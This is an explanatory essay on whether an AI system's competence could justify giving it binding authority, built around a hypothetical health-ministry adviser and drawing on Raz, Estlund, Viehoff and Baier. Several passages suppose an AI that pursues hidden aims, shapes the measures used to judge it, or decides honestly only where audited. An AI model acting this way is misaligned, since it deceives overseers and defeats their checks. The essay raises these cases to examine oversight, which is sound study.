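# Competence and Trustworthiness in Granting Authority to AI Systems

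## Advice, authority and trust: the basic ideas

Societies give people power for several reasons, including their skill at the job and some assurance that they will not abuse it. A good judge or minister is usually both skilled and trustworthy, so the two qualities are easy to confuse. They have to be judged separately in an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which may outperform every human official at a task while its aims remain hard to establish. Whether competence could justify giving such a system authority over people depends partly on an old question in political philosophy, whether the wise should rule, and partly on a newer one, how much people can learn about a machine's aims by watching it work.

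Imagine a health ministry that has taken advice from an AI system for several years. The system has made recommendations on 1,000 spending decisions, such as whether to buy a scanner for a rural hospital or how much flu vaccine to order, and a human official has made the final decision each time. Of those recommendations, 970 turned out to be right, a better record than any official in the ministry has. A bill before parliament would make the system's decisions binding, so that money would be spent without an official's approval.

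The bill would not make the system any better at judging hospitals. It would change what everybody else may do about its judgments.

### From recommending to deciding

Advice is a recommendation that its recipient is free to weigh and reject. Authority is a standing power to make decisions that others have a duty to follow. Philosophers sometimes call both "authority", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates them into theoretical and practical authority. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something about her health, but she can believe it and still turn down the operation. A speed limit gives drivers a reason to act, and it applies even to a driver who has good grounds for thinking it safe to go ten miles an hour faster.

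Most theorists agree that the driver's duty comes from the source of the rule and does not depend on the merits of the particular number. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz went further, arguing that people subject to an authoritative directive also may not act on certain competing reasons. For example, an employee may not drop a task her manager assigned on the grounds that she has thought of a more efficient one, but she may still refuse a dangerous task if the manager's authority does not cover it.

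Suppose the ministry's system keeps making mistakes at the old rate (an assumption that needs its own calculation). About 30 of the next 1,000 decisions will then be bad. An official who recognises one of them can now set the recommendation aside, but the bill would require her to carry it out. Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that officials will sometimes overrule the system when it is right, and that if this happens often enough, letting them refuse does more harm than good. They may be right about the results, but who is entitled to make the decision is a separate question.

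The system would also gain discretion, the range of choices that an authority may make without asking anyone. An adviser answers questions that someone else has framed. For all 1,000 decisions, officials had already drafted a proposal with a budget and a deadline before the system saw it. A system in charge of hospital spending would have to decide which hospitals to consider, how long a request can wait and when to make an exception. The record contains no examples of the system doing any of this.

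The minister asked for the system's advice and can stop asking, but a patient at the rural hospital never asked for it, and under the bill the system would decide whether she gets her scan nearby. John Locke held that no adult is by nature subject to another's commands, and modern consent theorists such as A. John Simmons conclude that only a person's own consent can make her subject to them. David Hume denied that staying in a country counts as consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he compared the resident to a man carried onto a ship against his will who stays aboard because the alternative is a stormy sea. Consent may be too strict a test, since hardly any government would pass it. Even so, the minister's satisfaction with her adviser is no substitute for whatever does justify authority over the patient.

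Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of making and enforcing binding decisions. A parking officer may tow a badly parked car, but a neighbour may not, even for the same good reason. Writers use the term differently. Dagger's *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law* describes the traditional account, on which legitimate rulers have a right to rule and their subjects therefore have an obligation to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes that some theorists deny that the obligation follows, or say that it follows only under further conditions. A 2014 post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians separates the duty to obey from the permissibility of enforcement with the example of a pacifist, who could think that people ought to obey a governing council and yet deny that anyone may use violence to make them. It is also possible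 that a government may enforce its laws on citizens who have no duty to obey. For the ministry's bill, hospitals must have a duty to accept the system's allocation, and it must be permissible for the state to make them accept it.

### Two appointments

Governments have already given AI systems both advisory and decision-making roles. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the Cabinet and the boards of federal bodies as an "advisory member" from January 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*.

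Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further. Its announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), presents a system named SKAI as an independent director with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's account of the year, *Board of Directors and its Committees*, lists SKAI as a participant in six of the seven meetings that followed its election on 26 September 2025. The board decides by simple majority and had six human members until 20 December, so SKAI's vote could have decided the outcome if they had split evenly.

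Kazakh company law casts some doubt on SKAI's vote. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that under this law a director "may only be a natural person" and may not delegate the job. SKAI cannot sign an absentee ballot, so a human has to do it, and a challenger could call that delegation. This matters in practice because 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 took place by absentee voting.

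A useful test of whether SKAI gives advice or has a vote, regardless of its title or the statute, is whether the person who signs the decision may refuse its recommendation. If she may not, SKAI in effect has a vote. The same test applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of describing how to do them. An agent that grants or refuses a permit makes the decision itself unless a human can stop it first. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the UAE aims to use agentic AI across half of its government sectors and operations within two years.

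The person who may refuse advice is also the obvious person to hold responsible for the result. In November 2026, a justice ministry official said that Russian law holds officials responsible for their decisions, including those made with the help of AI (РАПСИ, *Чиновники отвечают за принятые с помощью ИИ решения*, 2026). The ministry's bill would leave no official in place to refuse or to be held responsible.

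### Reliance and trust

The minister who acts on the system's recommendations relies on it. Reliance is acting on the expectation that someone or something will behave in a certain way, whatever the reason, as people do with alarm clocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes from Richard Holton the view that relying on something to happen doesn't require being certain that it will, only planning on it. Someone who doubts her old alarm clock can therefore still rely on it to wake her.

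Trust is reliance plus a further element. Someone who gives a friend a spare key is betrayed if the friend uses it to read her letters, but she can only be disappointed if her alarm clock fails to ring. Accounts of trust disagree about what the further element is. Annette Baier took it to be an expectation of goodwill, while Russell Hardin took it to be the belief that the trusted person has an interest of her own in taking the truster's interests into account.

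Most trust is also limited to particular things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts a neighbour to water a plant during the holidays but not to look after a daughter. The neighbour's perfect record with the plant is little help in deciding whether to trust them with the daughter. Similarly, 970 good recommendations are most directly evidence about whether to trust the system to make recommendations.

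Trust matters most when checking stops. Someone can rely on a person while watching and constraining his every move, but past some point she no longer trusts him, because trust involves leaving him some discretion and accepting the resulting vulnerability. Some precautions are compatible with trust. Parents who buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trust the teenager, but parents who follow the car all the way home do not. During the advisory years, the ministry's officials could inspect each recommendation before any money moved, so a cautious minister could have benefited from the system while suspecting the worst of it. Granting the system authority removes much of that inspection and widens its discretion, and so requires the trust that the ministry could do without while it was gathering evidence.

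Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust in a given matter. People may trust a charming swindler who doesn't deserve it, or refuse to lend a key to an honest lodger who does. A poll in which most citizens said they trusted a ministry's AI system would therefore be evidence of their attitude, but it would be evidence of the system's trustworthiness only if they had some way to judge it.

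Much of the worry about the trustworthiness of AI systems is about alignment. A system is aligned when its operative aims (those that actually steer its behaviour) match the aims of the people it should serve. A taxi driver who knows every street but takes a longer route to raise the fare is skilled but poorly aligned. A passenger who is new in town won't notice, because the taxi still reaches the right address.

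### What present systems are and what they can do

SKAI runs on a language model, as do most of the AI systems that now give general advice. A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the developer's computers adjust those numbers until the model predicts well how a text continues, across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it will continue a forged prescription about as easily as a medical textbook. In the second stage, people or other models rate its answers, or a program checks whether its solutions work, and further adjustments make highly rated behaviour more likely. Many developers then connect the model to tools such as web search and add filters that block certain requests. They may also write down the aims they want the system to have. But training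 selects for behaviour that scores well, and the developer has to infer the aims behind that behaviour from the behaviour itself or from study of the model's inner workings.

Equally able AI systems can differ in what they will agree to do. The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts access to it, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own specifications.

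Models are also replaced quickly. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models launched by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 14 of them by OpenAI. A ministry with a record of several years has therefore probably been advised by several models under one name. The model that would take power under the bill may have made few or none of the 970 good recommendations.

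The premise that a machine could give better advice than the officials is no longer far-fetched. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing. It also reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96 per cent success rate, almost the same as the ministry adviser's.

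AI ability remains uneven, though. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result on a test of both factual recall and invented answers, with a score of 54 on a scale from -100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). They left out government because they wanted to cover the fields where they expect AI to have the most effect.

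Strong results in mathematics or coding are not evidence of skill in political judgment, though a system may be excellent at both. Other people can check whether a browser has a flaw. Whether the ministry should have bought the scanner or hired more midwives depends partly on how to weigh a shorter journey for rural patients against safer births in the city, and there is no agreed answer to grade the system against. The 970 recommendations are better evidence than any examination because they concern health spending, but somebody still had to decide what counted as a correct recommendation.

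Even if the record is as good as it looks, authority may require more than competence. The political philosopher David Estlund thinks it does, and he calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge alone the expert/boss fallacy. If the missing part is goodwill, or interests that match those of the people who must obey, could a record of good advice ever supply it?

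## Whether being the best judge gives a right to rule

Supporters of the ministry's bill can argue that the AI adviser makes better decisions than the officials do, and that the better judge should decide, without claiming that the adviser cares about anybody. Philosophers call government on this principle epistocracy, from the Greek word for knowledge. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because he thought they knew best. John Stuart Mill wanted nearly everyone to have a vote, but educated people to have more than one.

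### The missing premise

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the argument from competence in numbered steps. Adapted to the ministry, they are:

1. Some spending decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on who decides.
2. The AI system knows better than the officials which decisions those are.
3. Whoever knows better which decisions to make should have the authority to make them.
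4. Therefore the AI system should have the authority to make the ministry's spending decisions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but people tend to go straight from the standards and the record to the conclusion, leaving out the claim that better knowledge brings authority. Estlund calls this the expert/boss fallacy. In a debate on Cato Unbound, an online magazine, he imagined the economist Bryan Caplan insisting that economists know best and should therefore get more votes. Estlund's answer to this kind of reasoning was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

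Lippert-Rasmussen isn't sure that "fallacy" is the right word, since the argument is valid once the missing premise, that knowledge brings authority, is added. The dispute is then about whether that premise is true. This correction seems fair, and it rightly puts the burden of proof on those who accept the premise.

An opponent of the bill could attack the other two premises instead, but that would be difficult. If no spending decision is better than any other, nobody can complain about a minister who forgets to order vaccine. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues more generally that if no political decision were better than another, it would be hard to make sense of how people criticise politicians or choose between candidates. It is also hard to deny that some people judge such matters better than others. Estlund grants both premises and rejects the third.

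Estlund first considers a blunt version of the principle, that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce laws. If Catholics were right about what the laws should be, they would then have a right to rule everyone else. If they were also powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether they were right. Estlund thinks the principle is no more plausible if economists replace Catholics, and it is no more plausible for an AI system.

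### Acceptable to every reasonable citizen

In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund proposes a stricter principle, that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if all reasonable citizens could accept it. He counts a citizen as reasonable if their view is neither crazy nor vicious, even if it is mistaken. A man who objects to an arrangement because it does not make him king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies, cannot block it, but someone who denies that the pope has special moral knowledge can block rule by the pope, even if the pope does have that knowledge. Estlund assumes this last judgment without arguing for it, and he never says exactly where the line between reasonable and unreasonable views falls.

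He tests the principle on Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, which he considers the hardest case. He accepts that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely than a badly educated one, other things equal. But the educated part of an existing population might not rule more wisely than the whole, because educated people may differ from the rest in other ways. If they were more racist than their neighbours, for example, their racism might cancel out the benefit of their education.

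Giving the extra votes only to a group of graduates that matches the population in race, class and gender would correct only for those traits. The organisers could also match the group for religion if a doubter raised it, but nobody can realistically measure whether the group still contains too many racists, and it may have damaging traits that nobody has thought of. Estlund imagines, without claiming it is true, that the educated are more sexually frustrated than other people, that nobody knows this, and that it makes them rule with an irrational puritanism. His argument requires only that a citizen could suspect something like this without being crazy or vicious, and the history of privileged groups gives her some reason for suspicion.

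The worry readily applies to an AI system, because training that selects for high scores also keeps any other trait that comes with them. Suppose the ministry's system learned from hospital records. It could become excellent at predicting what a treatment does for people who go to hospital, while giving almost no weight to people who never go, since the records don't include them. An alert official might notice this, but she would be less likely to notice a slight preference for projects that show results before the next evaluation. Correcting the sample would not help here either, because there is only one system, and a thousand copies of it would share the same bias. Advice from several developers' systems would help only to the extent that the systems had different faults.

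The bill has an important advantage, however, because the ministry's record measures the recommendations themselves, whereas a university degree is only an indirect sign of good political judgment. If a hidden trait had been spoiling the advice, we would expect more than 30 bad recommendations in 1,000. This is a good reply if future decisions resemble past ones and the graders didn't have the same blind spot. They may have, since they may have worked from the same hospital records.

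According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), democratic theorists usually object to epistocracy because reasonable people will disagree about who knows best, and because even people who do know best may be biased. A public record of 970 good recommendations would settle much of that disagreement. It is weaker evidence against bias, particularly a bias that has so far made little difference.

### Objections to Estlund's test

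Lippert-Rasmussen points out that hidden traits can also help. Educated people might be less prejudiced than everyone else, in which case their extra votes would do more good than Mill expected. His more serious objection is that someone has to make the decision, so a suspicion about unidentified traits can't be a reason to reject one arrangement if it applies equally to all of them. An equal vote might favour a majority with an undetected prejudice, just as an unequal vote might favour a minority with one.

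The ministry's officials could also have undetected traits that distort their judgment, so the mere possibility that the system has such traits is no reason to prefer the officials. An opponent of the bill needs some reason to think that the system is more likely to have them, or that its traits would do more damage. She might point out that people have studied the prejudices of officials for centuries, but those of language models for only a few years.

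Estlund could also say that the officials' authority never depended on their being wiser than the patients. He is reluctant to reject the greater power of legislators, judges and appointed officials, and does not defend equal power for everyone. A patient can accept that an official was appointed under rules made by an elected parliament without accepting that the official knows best. In the argument from competence, the whole justification is a comparison of ability, which she would have to accept.

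Even so, Estlund's test does not exclude every form of epistocracy. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a country in which almost everyone is a Nazi. Estlund does not count Nazi views as reasonable, so his test would not stop the few decent citizens from ruling on the grounds that they know better. Lippert-Rasmussen also asks why adults may deny children the vote, since a government elected by adults might spend too much on Alzheimer's disease and too little on schools. Estlund admits in a footnote that the case of children challenges his argument, but he does not answer the challenge.

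Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, tries to get around the test. He concedes that any choice of experts is open to reasonable objection, but argues that nobody reasonable could object to excluding people who are clearly ignorant. That would support taking spending decisions away from an official who can't read a budget, but it wouldn't support the bill, because removing her doesn't settle who or what should replace her.

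Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the premise that better knowledge brings authority for his own reason, which holds even if everyone agrees about who the experts are. The options open to decision-makers can depend on who they are, since people often put more effort into carrying out a decision they helped to make. For example, the system's vaccination plan might reach 90,000 people if the clinics carried it out fully, while a plan the officials drew up with the clinics would reach 80,000. If the clinics achieve 70 per cent of a plan imposed on them and 90 per cent of one they helped to write, the officials' plan reaches more people, 72,000 compared with 63,000. With other numbers the system's plan could reach more, and Lippert-Rasmussen claims only that superior knowledge doesn't always warrant authority.

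Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any human or group of humans. Some of these objections may not apply because an AI system does not belong to a social class and has no salary to protect, though it may still have the kind of unidentified trait that Estlund had in mind. Donahue thinks that another objection succeeds against every form of epistocracy, which is that epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. For example, citizens who abolish a cruel punishment after years of argument can take credit for the change, but they could hardly do so if an AI had ordered it, even though the prisoners would be just as safe.

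Donahue's objection would hold even if the system were completely trustworthy. It seems to matter more for some decisions than others. A people loses very little if a machine works out how many doses of flu vaccine to order, but it may lose a lot if the machine decides whether foreigners without papers can use the hospitals.

### Authority as a service

Raz's account of authority gives supporters of the bill their best chance of showing that competence can justify authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to another's. He defends what he calls the service conception, which holds that an authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do.

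Its central principle is the normal justification thesis. One person has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that apply to her by treating the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For instance, a hospital manager has a duty to spend public money where it does the most good, but she is fond of her own hospital and overestimates its need for a scanner. If she would do her duty more reliably by obeying the ministry's system, the thesis counts in favour of the system's authority over her.

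Suppose the ministry's best official, judging alone, would get 100 of the 1,000 decisions wrong. If she obeyed the system, she would make 30 mistakes. If she overruled it every time she disagreed, she would be back to 100. This helps to explain Raz's rule against acting on certain competing reasons. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, quotes him as saying that the directive is meant to replace those reasons.

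But the bill would replace an official who reads the system's recommendation and may refuse it, not one who judges alone. Suppose the system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 30 of them bad, and she refuses 40. If 15 of those 40 were bad, she prevents 15 mistakes and makes 25 new ones, so there are 40 mistakes instead of 30. If 25 were bad, she prevents 25 and makes 15, so there are 20. She does better than the system whenever more than half of her refusals are correct. The competence case for the bill therefore depends less on the 970 good recommendations than on how often officials were right to refuse.

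The thesis also has to hold separately for each person who must obey. An epidemiologist who predicts flu better than the system would have no duty under the thesis to accept its vaccine orders, though she might have to accept its decisions about scanners. But a government claims authority over everyone in its territory.

Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Viehoff mentions romantic choices as an example that fails this condition, since a man might reasonably choose his own wife even if his aunt would choose a better one. Vaccine orders pass easily, because almost nobody cares about deciding the number of doses for herself. It is less clear whether a town should let someone else decide how much to spend on helping its old people die at home. The same system could satisfy the normal justification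 thesis on both questions and still have a claim to authority only over vaccine orders.

Other philosophers think the service conception leaves something out even when both conditions hold. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, discuss an attack by Stephen Darwall, who proposes a "second-personal" account. Roughly, Darwall thinks authority depends on one person's standing to make demands of another, and good guidance doesn't provide that standing. A patient would do well to follow his dentist's instructions about flossing, but she can't order him to floss. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. A parliament does not seem to lose its authority over tax whenever a university department becomes better at tax policy.

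### Recognising the expert

Viehoff accepts, for the sake of argument, that an expert's authority could rest on the service she provides, but asks whether people could use that service. Obeying an expert is supposed to make up for a person's own unreliability, but it can do so only if the person is better at recognising the expert than at judging the matter directly, and by a wide enough margin to cover the expert's own mistakes. Raz also requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, but Viehoff's condition compares two abilities of the same person. Placani criticises Raz's condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

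Viehoff's requirement can be hard to meet for the official who is right nine times out of ten on her own. The system is right 97 per cent of the time, so if the other advisers were always wrong, she would have to choose the system about 93 per cent of the time to do as well as she does alone (0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90). The requirement is easier to meet if the other advisers are also fairly good. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, she has to choose the system only about 59 per cent of the time.

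Experts in many skills are easy to recognise. Viehoff observes that he can't make shoes but can tell whether a pair fits him. Moral judgment is different, he argues, because assessing an expert's past decisions takes the same ability as making them. A citizen who thinks rural patients deserve priority will count a scanner bought for them as a success, while her neighbour, who would have hired midwives, counts it as a failure. Both might sincerely look for the best moral judge and choose different ones. Political authority requires most citizens to be under the same authority, so expertise cannot establish it in a country with deep moral disagreements.

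Citizens could instead identify their ruler by some mark that happens to go with expertise, as children obey their parents without checking their qualifications. For example, a law might require everyone to obey whichever system holds a government certificate. Viehoff doubts that this would last in politics. Authority brings rewards, so people would try to get the mark without the skill, and citizens who did not know why the mark mattered could not tell when it no longer indicated expertise.

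How far his argument counts against the ministry's system depends on what the system decides. Ordering vaccine is much like making shoes, because anyone can count the unused doses and the patients who went without. Viehoff allows that if citizens already had a democratically imposed duty to limit infection, a government's chief scientist might have authority over how to do it. He doesn't regard this as a central case of political authority, because somebody else has already settled the aim. Choosing between the scanner and the midwives, however, involves deciding what the aim should be.

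Supporters of the bill have a better reply, which is that the duty to obey comes from parliament and the system's skill only qualifies it for the post. Viehoff is more sympathetic to this claim than to the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts. If an office already has authority, people benefit when a more reliable holder fills it, even if they can't tell that she is more reliable. He denies that experts have a right to office, and warns that rules made to last for decades may select for abilities that later problems do not require. But he agrees that reliability is a reason for choosing one candidate over another. Competence must then be weighed against the office's other requirements.

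### When nobody else can keep score

All of this assumes that people can tell how well the system is doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what happens when an AI system is so much more capable than its overseers that they can't judge its performance. Raz's account looks promising at first, because citizens don't need to follow the system's reasoning if they can check its results. Legislators oversee central banks this way. Few legislators could set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and replace her.

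Rost sees two difficulties in checking the results of a vastly more capable system. Its decisions may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise. It may also be able to anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. Suppose the ministry's system closes a rural clinic and its patients stop seeking treatment. The waiting list gets shorter, which looks like an improvement. An overseer could add a measure of untreated illness, but she would have to think of it first, and if the gap in ability is large enough, only the system might be able to identify the missing measures.

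This is worse when people can't understand the reasons for a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without understandable justifications look arbitrary even when they are correct. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet inspect, which better research tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. Only the second kind makes public justification impossible in principle.

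The ministry's adviser is probably not in that position, since humans graded all 1,000 of its recommendations and found 30 bad. Rost's argument applies more to its successors. As a system improves, the case for giving it authority based on its ability gets stronger, but its overseers become less able to check that ability.

### Doubting the motives of a good judge

Much of this debate deliberately leaves out bad motives. Estlund supposes that his experts would do what they thought best for everyone, and remarks that without goodwill an education might only make a bad person more dangerous. Lippert-Rasmussen assumes that the rulers are incorruptible, while admitting that many readers will consider corruption the most powerful objection. Rost assumes that the AI system at least tries to carry out its mandate. Philosophers can sensibly make these assumptions to examine whether knowledge alone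 could justify authority, but a parliament voting on the ministry's bill can't.

Two systems could give the ministry the same advice on all 1,000 decisions but have different aims. One might aim to improve patients' health, while the other aims to increase its developer's income and gives good advice because that keeps the contract. A reasonable citizen could accept every figure in the record, agree that the system judges hospital spending better than any official, and still vote against the bill because she doesn't know which kind of system she would have to obey.

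A follower of Raz might answer that her doubt is really about results. If the system would abuse its power, people would do worse by obeying it, so the normal justification thesis already denies it authority. On that view, motives matter only as a guide to what the system will do. This may well be right, but it doesn't help the bill, because predicting what the system will do still requires evidence about its motives, and agreement about its ability doesn't provide that evidence. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) lists empirical verification, trust and aligned interests as often missing when computational systems exercise power. The ministry's record provides some of the verification.

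Lippert-Rasmussen's demand for consistency applies here too, because officials can also have bad motives. But people know a lot about what tempts officials, and governments have had a long time to design audits and prisons with those temptations in mind. The citizen's doubt about the system is reasonable to the extent that she knows less about its aims than about officials' motives. Making the system more competent would not remove that doubt, since a system with the wrong aims would use the extra skill to pursue them.

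## Trust as reliance on goodwill

A citizen who accepts every figure in the ministry's record and still votes against the bill wants something besides competence. On Annette Baier's account, she wants grounds for expecting goodwill. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier complained that moral philosophers had given contracts a great deal of attention and trust very little. She suspected that this was because most of them were men who thought mainly about dealings between equals. An infant can't make a contract with her mother the way two merchants of similar power can with each other. Many of Baier's examples involve one person in the power of another, as a patient would be under the bill.

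### Handing things over

Baier starts from the fact that people cannot look after everything they care about without help. Parents need babysitters, and sick people need surgeons. Anyone in a position to look after something can also damage it, so accepting help means accepting a risk. Baier therefore treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something the first person values.

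The trusted person needs some discretion, because nobody can give instructions for everything that might happen. A reader of Baier's paper objected that a parent who sends a child to post a letter gives him no discretion. Baier replied that on Inauguration Day in Washington the child might find the mailbox sealed for security, and that the parent trusts him to bring the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge. Discretion also has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well.

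A householder lets a plumber choose how to clear the drain because she doesn't know how to do it herself. If he damages the pipes on purpose, he can claim he made an honest choice that turned out badly, and she may believe him and hire him again. Baier thinks the special danger of trust is that it exposes people to this kind of disguised ill will and to harm they haven't noticed yet. People who trust someone depend on his goodwill as well as his competence, and they also trust him not to mislead them about how he has used his discretion.

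Under the bill, patients would be in the householder's position. A decision the system made for a bad reason could look just like an honest mistake.

Baier says reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in another's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. Supporters of the bill could appeal to the weaker standard, since nobody has found ill will in 1,000 recommendations. That standard is sensible for strangers in a library, most of whom are harmless, but it seems too weak for a health budget, because hidden ill will might have left no evidence for the ministry to find.

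### Disappointment and betrayal

People can be betrayed only when they depend on someone's attitude towards them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used him as a clock because his habits were so regular. Baier says that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since his habits had nothing to do with them.

People can depend on each other's psychology in many ways without trusting each other. Shoppers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poison off his shelves. They trust him if they also think he doesn't want to harm them. In practice most shoppers do both, and it may take a crisis to show whether they were depending on his concern for profits or on his goodwill.

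In her 1991 Tanner lectures at Princeton, Baier argues that trustworthiness is more than dependability. She retells a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son into jumping into a swimming pool and then fails to catch him. The mother slaps the father. The boy grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, although anyone could have counted on her, like "a well-programmed robot", to attack whoever endangered her child. The father had only misjudged a game he wanted the boy to enjoy, and Baier thinks incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will.

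A patient might still prefer the robot, and she would probably be right if she only needs it to order the right number of vaccine doses every autumn. Predictable behaviour helps her less, and goodwill would matter most, when the system has to decide something nobody foresaw, because there is then little past behaviour to predict from.

### Could both sides know everything?

Baier doesn't think trust is always good. The members of a death squad may trust each other completely. In 1986 she proposed testing whether a trust relationship is morally decent by considering whether it would survive if each side learned what the other relies on to keep it going.

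Baier applies the test to a husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. Suppose he relies partly on her fear that he would take the children and leave her in poverty. Once she realises this, she has a reason to look for ways to escape his power. Or suppose she secretly ignores his wishes and relies on him being too dim to notice. Once he realises this, he will start paying attention. In both cases the relationship fails the test. If instead each relies on the other's love for the children, learning this will probably strengthen the relationship. Baier says the same of professional pride. A surgeon who learns that her patients count on her pride in her work has, if anything, one more reason to operate well.

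Simpson (2023) similarly argues in *Trust: A Philosophical Study* that two people can openly say they are relying on trust, whereas deceit works only while it stays hidden. He adds that threats can also work in the open, which is awkward for Baier's test. A servant may know that his master relies on his fear and still be afraid. Baier assumes that people have enough pride to resist once they know, and admits that if they don't, some horrendous relationships may pass her test. She also accepts that some fear is proper, as in the public's reliance on the police to prevent crime.

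To apply the test, the ministry could ask whether it could publish everything it relies on. Suppose its auditors check only decisions about city hospitals, and it counts on the system not finding this out. If the system decides honestly only because of the audits, rural patients will lose their protection as soon as it learns that decisions about rural hospitals aren't checked. If the ministry instead chose decisions to audit at random, it could announce its method without weakening the audits much.

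Baier herself came to doubt the test. In 1986 she worried that it examines one relationship at a time, although people trust each other in networks, and that inspecting healthy trust can destroy it. By 1991 she thought the test unusable, partly because it requires a better understanding of human motives than anyone has. Her doubts are a strong reason not to use the test to certify that an arrangement is sound, but a weaker reason not to use it to reject one, since a ministry that already knows it is relying on ignorance doesn't need deep insight into motives.

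### The swindler

Relying on another person's goodwill is not enough for trust, because a swindler can rely on a victim's goodwill without trusting her. In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Cogley imagines the American fraudster Bernard Madoff telling a kind woman that he has raised nearly all the capital for a wonderful investment, but that he and the others will miss the opportunity without her money. Madoff is relying on her goodwill. He may be disappointed if she turns him down, but he doesn't trust her, because it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed.

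Baier could reply that Madoff hasn't given the woman anything of his own to look after. This may deal with the example, but it means goodwill alone doesn't distinguish trust from reliance.

The philosopher Karen Jones had already added a condition in 1996. On her account, someone who trusts is optimistic about the other person's goodwill and competence in some matter, and also expects her to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". A philanthropist who wishes everyone well but gives no weight to the fact that a particular family is counting on her does not meet this condition. Madoff's victim still meets it, because he chose his story to make her feel that he was counting on her.

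Richard Holton proposed, and Pamela Hieronymi developed, the view that to trust someone is to rely on her from the "participant stance", the attitude people take towards others as responsible agents. Cogley doubts that this helps. A driver at a crossroads relies on other motorists to stop, and may know that they do so because they fear accidents and fines. If one of them drives on, the driver may well be angry, but she hasn't betrayed him.

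Cogley's solution is that people who trust believe they are entitled to the other person's goodwill. Friends owe each other goodwill, but people don't owe it to someone who is robbing them, so this seems right about Madoff. It also means that the citizen assessing the bill should ask whether patients are entitled to the system's goodwill, as well as whether it has any. If an official is kind to patients only as a favour, they have no grounds for complaint when she stops. Cogley takes his main examples from friendship, romance and parenthood, and leaves open whether doctors and patients have a relationship of this kind.

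Cogley also disagrees with Jones about optimism. A woman whose husband has been unfaithful may decide not to check up on him while he is away, because checking would make her miserable and upset the children. She may hope that he will be faithful without believing that he will. Cogley says that she entrusts the marriage to him but does not trust him, since entrusting is an action and people can do it as a gamble. Parliament could also pass the ministry's bill as a gamble, if it thought the officials were bad enough to make the risk worthwhile. Patients would then depend on the system although nobody trusted it.

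### An official who doesn't care

A benefits officer might have no particular feeling for the people who apply to her, but still read every file carefully, pay what the law allows and refuse her cousin as readily as a stranger, because she thinks people should do their jobs properly. Applicants would be right to trust her. If she began losing their files on purpose, she would betray them, even though she never cared about them.

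Baier's account can include this officer, but only by broadening the idea of goodwill. Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, reads Baier as requiring no particular motive, as long as the motives for keeping trust are stronger than the motives for breaking it. The officer's pride in her work would then be enough, but counting it as goodwill means that goodwill no longer requires concern for the person who trusts.

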